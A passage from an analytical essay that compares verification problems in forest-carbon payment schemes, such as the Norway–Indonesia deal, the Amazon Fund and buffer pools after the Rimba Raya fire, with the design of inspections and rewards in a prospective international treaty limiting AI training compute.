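Norway had not paid the $56 million when Indonesia ended the agreement on 10 September 2021, giving non-payment as a reason. Norway replied that officials were still working out how to transfer the money in a way that satisfied both countries' rules. A year later the two countries signed a new partnership, and Norway paid before the end of 2022.

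Indonesia and Norway had both accepted the number of tonnes, so more accurate forest maps would not have prevented the break. Indonesia had to measure, report and submit to verification, but Norway, the payer, had no matching duty, and no inspector checked whether it had kept its side of the agreement.

### The Amazon Fund

Brazil set up the Amazon Fund in 2008, and Norway has supplied most of its money. In 2019 Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that ran the fund, and in August Norway stopped paying into it. Projects already under way could continue, but the fund approved no new ones until Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to the presidency in January 2023 and restored the committees.

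The fund recovered gradually. Climate Funds Update counts five new projects in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 23 in 2025, when approvals reached a record $378 million. The fund has now approved $1.24 billion for 141 projects, more than any other dedicated REDD+ fund.

INPE's satellites measured the Amazon throughout the freeze, and their figures gave donors good reason to worry. Norway's immediate complaint, however, was that Brazil had broken the fund's governance rules. Donors could stop future payments, but that did little to restrain a president who didn't want the money on their terms.

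### Norway and Guyana

In November 2009 Norway offered Guyana up to $250 million by 2015 if it kept yearly forest loss below 0.056 per cent, with smaller payments if loss went somewhat higher. In a 2019 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt compared Guyana with a synthetic control made from other countries. They estimated that the agreement cut tree cover loss by 35 per cent in 2010–2015 and avoided 12.8 million tonnes of CO2. If Norway had paid the full amount, it would have paid about $20 for each tonne avoided.

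Tree loss in Guyana rose again after the payments ended. This suggests that the payments had reduced tree loss, but only while they lasted. The evidence is limited because it comes from one country, which also elected a new government in 2015. Guyana later found new income by selling the credits described earlier.

### Which failures were about measurement?

| Case | Did the parties dispute the measurement? | What went wrong |
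|---|---|---|
| Norway and Indonesia | No | The governments could not agree how to transfer the money |
| Amazon Fund | Bolsonaro did, but INPE's yearly survey confirmed the rise | Brazil dissolved the fund's committees and Norway stopped paying |
| Norway and Guyana | No | The payments ended |
| Kariba, Zimbabwe | Yes | The forecast was far too high, and the developer left before Verra could correct it |

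Kariba is the only case in which better data would have changed the outcome. Governments ended or suspended the other three arrangements for reasons that had little to do with data quality. Accurate data still made it easier to repair them. Norway and Indonesia could return to the agreed figure of 11.2 million tonnes after a year without an agreement, and donors to the Amazon Fund could see forest clearing fall once Brazil resumed enforcement.

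### When a credited forest burns

A country reverses an earlier saving if it clears more forest than its baseline, but not if it only returns to the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 100,000 hectares a year and the country clears 80,000, saving 20,000. If it clears 100,000 the next year, it saves nothing that year, but the first 20,000 hectares are still standing. If it clears 120,000, it cancels the earlier saving.

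Carbon programmes insure against reversals with buffer pools. Each project puts some of its credits into a common reserve instead of selling them. When a forest burns, the registry cancels enough reserve credits to cover the loss, so the buyers' credits remain valid. This works well when losses are independent. Suppose 100 projects have each sold 1 million credits and put another 150,000 into the pool, for a reserve of 15 million. If five projects lose the carbon behind half the credits they sold, the registry cancels 2.5 million reserve credits. If a regional drought causes the same loss at 40 projects, covering it would take 20 million credits, 5 million more than the pool holds.

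Indonesia had such a drought in 2026, during a strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that brings dry weather to Borneo. Hadi (2026), in *Forest fires cloud Indonesia’s bid for conservation funding at COP31*, reported that about 202,000 hectares of land and forest had burned by July. Hanung (2026), in *Wildfire emissions may cause Indonesia to miss climate target*, compared the year's fire emissions by September with those of 74 coal-fired power plants. The fire emissions threaten Indonesia's goal, supported by the renewed partnership with Norway, of making its forests and land absorb more carbon than they release by 2030.

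In mid-August fire entered Rimba Raya, a project on carbon-rich peatland in southern Borneo that has issued 33.6 million credits. The non-profit CarbonPlan, which scrutinises carbon offsets, traced the damage with NASA's fire-detection data. Badgley (2026), in *Rimba Raya, the fifth largest offset project in the world, has burned*, put the burned share at a little over 25 per cent. To estimate the carbon lost, he used the project's report on smaller fires in 2010 and 2011, which had cost 47.1 credits per hectare:

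47,237 hectares × 0.25 × 47.1 credits per hectare ≈ 556,000 credits

The estimate is rough because peat burns to different depths, and a fire in a severe drought may release much more per hectare than the earlier fires did. Even so, the estimated loss is under 2 per cent of the credits issued, and the project had put 3.8 million credits into Verra's buffer pool, almost seven times the estimate.

But Verra had placed all 3.8 million "On hold", so they could not be used to cover losses. Badgley could not establish why, but suspects the project's legal trouble was the reason. In 2024 an Indonesian ministry revoked the project's licence. The project then accounted for 6.84 per cent of the world's credits from protecting natural areas, according to S&P Global's *Wide swathe of carbon market exposed to Indonesia's Rimba Raya project* (2024). CarbonPlan (2024) calculated that replacing all the project's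 credits would take about 46 per cent of the 72.3 million in Verra's pool. Covering the revocation could therefore have taken 60 times as many credits as covering the estimated loss from the fires.

Indonesia also stopped exports of forest credits for three years. In July 2026, it cleared four forestry projects to issue credits, according to Jain (2026), *Indonesia clears forestry projects to issue carbon credits after three-year freeze*.

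Researchers doubt that the pools are big enough even for natural losses. Lang (2026), in *The Rimba Raya REDD project has been severely burned*, cites a 2025 study in *Global Change Biology* that found them too small. Its lead author, William Anderegg, said that nobody could tell what science the contributions were based on. Registries can also make a pool look healthier by recording losses late. California's forest offset scheme had an official balance of 28.3 million credits in 2025, but CarbonPlan (2025) found that including one fire the state had not yet counted would reduce it by roughly 10 per cent. In July 2026 another fire burned more than half of a single project, and CarbonPlan (2026) expected this to reduce the pool by a further 2 per cent.

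### Paying for forest that is still standing

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility, which Brazil launched at the COP30 climate conference in 2025, avoids several of these problems by paying for standing forest, which is visible. Each year it would pay a country about $4 per hectare of standing tropical forest if the country clears less than 0.5 per cent of its forest a year. Under the published design, each cleared hectare would also cancel the payment on at least 100 others.

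Guyana's 18 million hectares would earn $72 million a year. Guyana has recently cleared about 8,000 hectares a year, which would mean a deduction of $3.2 million. Nobody would have to forecast how much it might have cleared, so Guyana would gain nothing from an allowance for future mines. Reversals would also be simpler, because each payment covers one year of standing forest rather than a permanent tonne of carbon. A fire would reduce next year's payment but wouldn't undo this year's.

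The design has other problems. Much of the money would go to forest that nobody was about to clear, which is fair as a reward for conservation but makes the payments a poor measure of how much clearing the scheme prevents. The government receives the payment, but a farmer or miner decides whether to clear, and the land may be worth more to them than $400 a hectare. Payments also still depend on the accuracy of the satellite map. If it missed 5,000 cleared hectares in Guyana, the country would gain $2 million a year. Companies can't use the payments to offset their emissions, so the facility can't raise money from the carbon market.

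The Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF) needs another source of money, and plans to get it by investing. Sponsor governments would put in $25 billion, private investors would lend another $100 billion, and the fund would pay forest countries from what it earned above the investors' return. Paying $4 a hectare on a billion hectares would take $4 billion a year, or 3.2 per cent of the $125 billion. With only $10 billion from sponsors and a proportionate amount from investors, the same margin would cover 400 million hectares. *The Clock is Ticking for TFFF* (2026), by the campaign group Global Forest Coalition, objects to the reliance on private investors and on developing countries' debt, and says that Lula's re-election saved the plan only for now.

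The facility may have solved the baseline problem, but it has struggled to raise money. A year after its launch, it had an interim charter, a board and a home at the World Bank but was still billions of dollars short, according to Eco-Business' *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility turns one, and is billions short*. Norway will not release its money unless sponsor countries reach $10 billion by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Canada Commits Up to C$560 Million to Tropical Forest Facility* (2026). In mid-November, commitments were $2.1 billion short, according to EconoTimes' *Tropical Forest Forever Facility Faces $2.1 Billion Commitment Gap for 2026 Goal* (2026). The Netherlands had promised up to $500 million at the COP31 conference that month, which Human Rights Watch welcomed in *Hope for World’s Forests and Their Defenders at COP31* (2026).

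### When a wrong verdict costs more than money

A carbon buyer who doubts a result can pay for fewer tonnes, and a fund covering many countries can let the errors average out. Neither remedy suits an agreement on AI. Each side would accept limits mainly because it believed the other was keeping to them, and a discount can't make up for a risk to a government's security.

If inspectors miss a violation, one country may gain a decisive lead or build an AI system that nobody can control. If they wrongly accuse a country of cheating, it may leave the agreement, or the other side may resume training or attack a compliant data centre.

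False alarms would be common even with good inspectors if violations were rare. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites a year, two of which are cheating. Their method catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest sites.

| | Cheating sites flagged | Honest sites flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |
| After a second, independent check of flagged sites | 1.6 | 0.1 | 94% |

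The second check nearly eliminates false alarms, but it takes time and raises the chance of missing a violation from 10 to 19 per cent. A sensible treaty would therefore require only closer inspection after a first alarm, and reserve penalties for cases that several methods had confirmed. The forest funds had little need for such steps, because a wrongly rejected result cost a country some income and the country could apply again.

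### A model cannot be untrained

Errors in forest payments can be corrected after long delays because carbon is interchangeable. Verra discovered the excess credits from Kariba years later, but it could still ask the developer to buy and cancel credits from other projects. If the developer had done so, and those credits had been sound, the atmosphere would have been no worse off. But if a state trains a forbidden model, other states can't make up for it by deleting models of their own.

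They could demand that the violator delete the weights, but inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy. They could also try to deny the violator the chips to run the model, which would limit how much work the model could do but would not stop it from running. Ten H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the 750-gigabyte model in the earlier example, and MIRI's draft treaty would not monitor so small a group.

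Late detection is therefore much more harmful for AI than for forests. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would exceed the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. If nobody noticed until the next update of the chip register, up to 90 days later, the chips could have done 31 times that amount. Yearly checks, which are normal for forests, would be nearly useless for AI.

An AI agreement can limit the harm from a small violation by setting its cap well below the dangerous level, though it can't hold a reserve of spare models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. With today's algorithms, a state that trained a model at four or five times the cap would get roughly what anyone can already download.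 That margin shrinks as algorithms improve, and a violation at 31 times the cap would go well past it.

This argument is strongest for a model that can copy itself, design weapons or speed up AI research. For many weaker systems, a violation would matter less each year as permitted technology caught up.

### Paying states not to build

Some proposals would reward countries for holding back. Scher and colleagues would offer them security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. In 2024 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", under which the United States and its allies would share the benefits of AI with countries that accepted safety rules and helped stop dangerous systems from spreading. Both resemble the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons.

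North Korea shows how a reward for restraint can fail. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. Inspectors confirmed the freeze at the declared sites. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a weapon in 2006. The promised reward was delayed, as in Norway's deal with Indonesia, and the forbidden activity moved to a place the inspectors weren't watching.

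Rewards would also bring the baseline problem into AI agreements. If a coalition paid each state according to how much computing it gave up, a country with no serious programme could announce one just to be paid for cancelling it.

A flat reward for each year of clean inspections avoids this, as the forest facility does by paying for hectares. Most members would receive it for giving up something they could never have built, but the total need not be large. Giving 100 countries the use of 1,000 H100s each would take 100,000 chips, less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. However, the reward has to be large enough to tempt the few countries that could build a dangerous model, and 1,000 chips would be trivial for them.

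The reward would also be the thing the agreement restricts. A thousand H100s could exceed the 10²⁴ cap within weeks, so the coalition would have to keep the chips in monitored data centres and let members use them remotely. The host could then cut off a violator at once, which a seller could not do after shipping the chips. But the host could also cut off a member over a trade dispute, and a government that feared this might prefer to build its own data centres. To make the offer credible, the agreement would need to guarantee access unless inspectors reported a violation, and someone other than the host would have to decide whether to end access.

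The United States and China have little use for such rewards, since both have large AI industries. Each would want the agreement to provide evidence that the other was complying, and neither could get more of that evidence by exaggerating its plans after signing.
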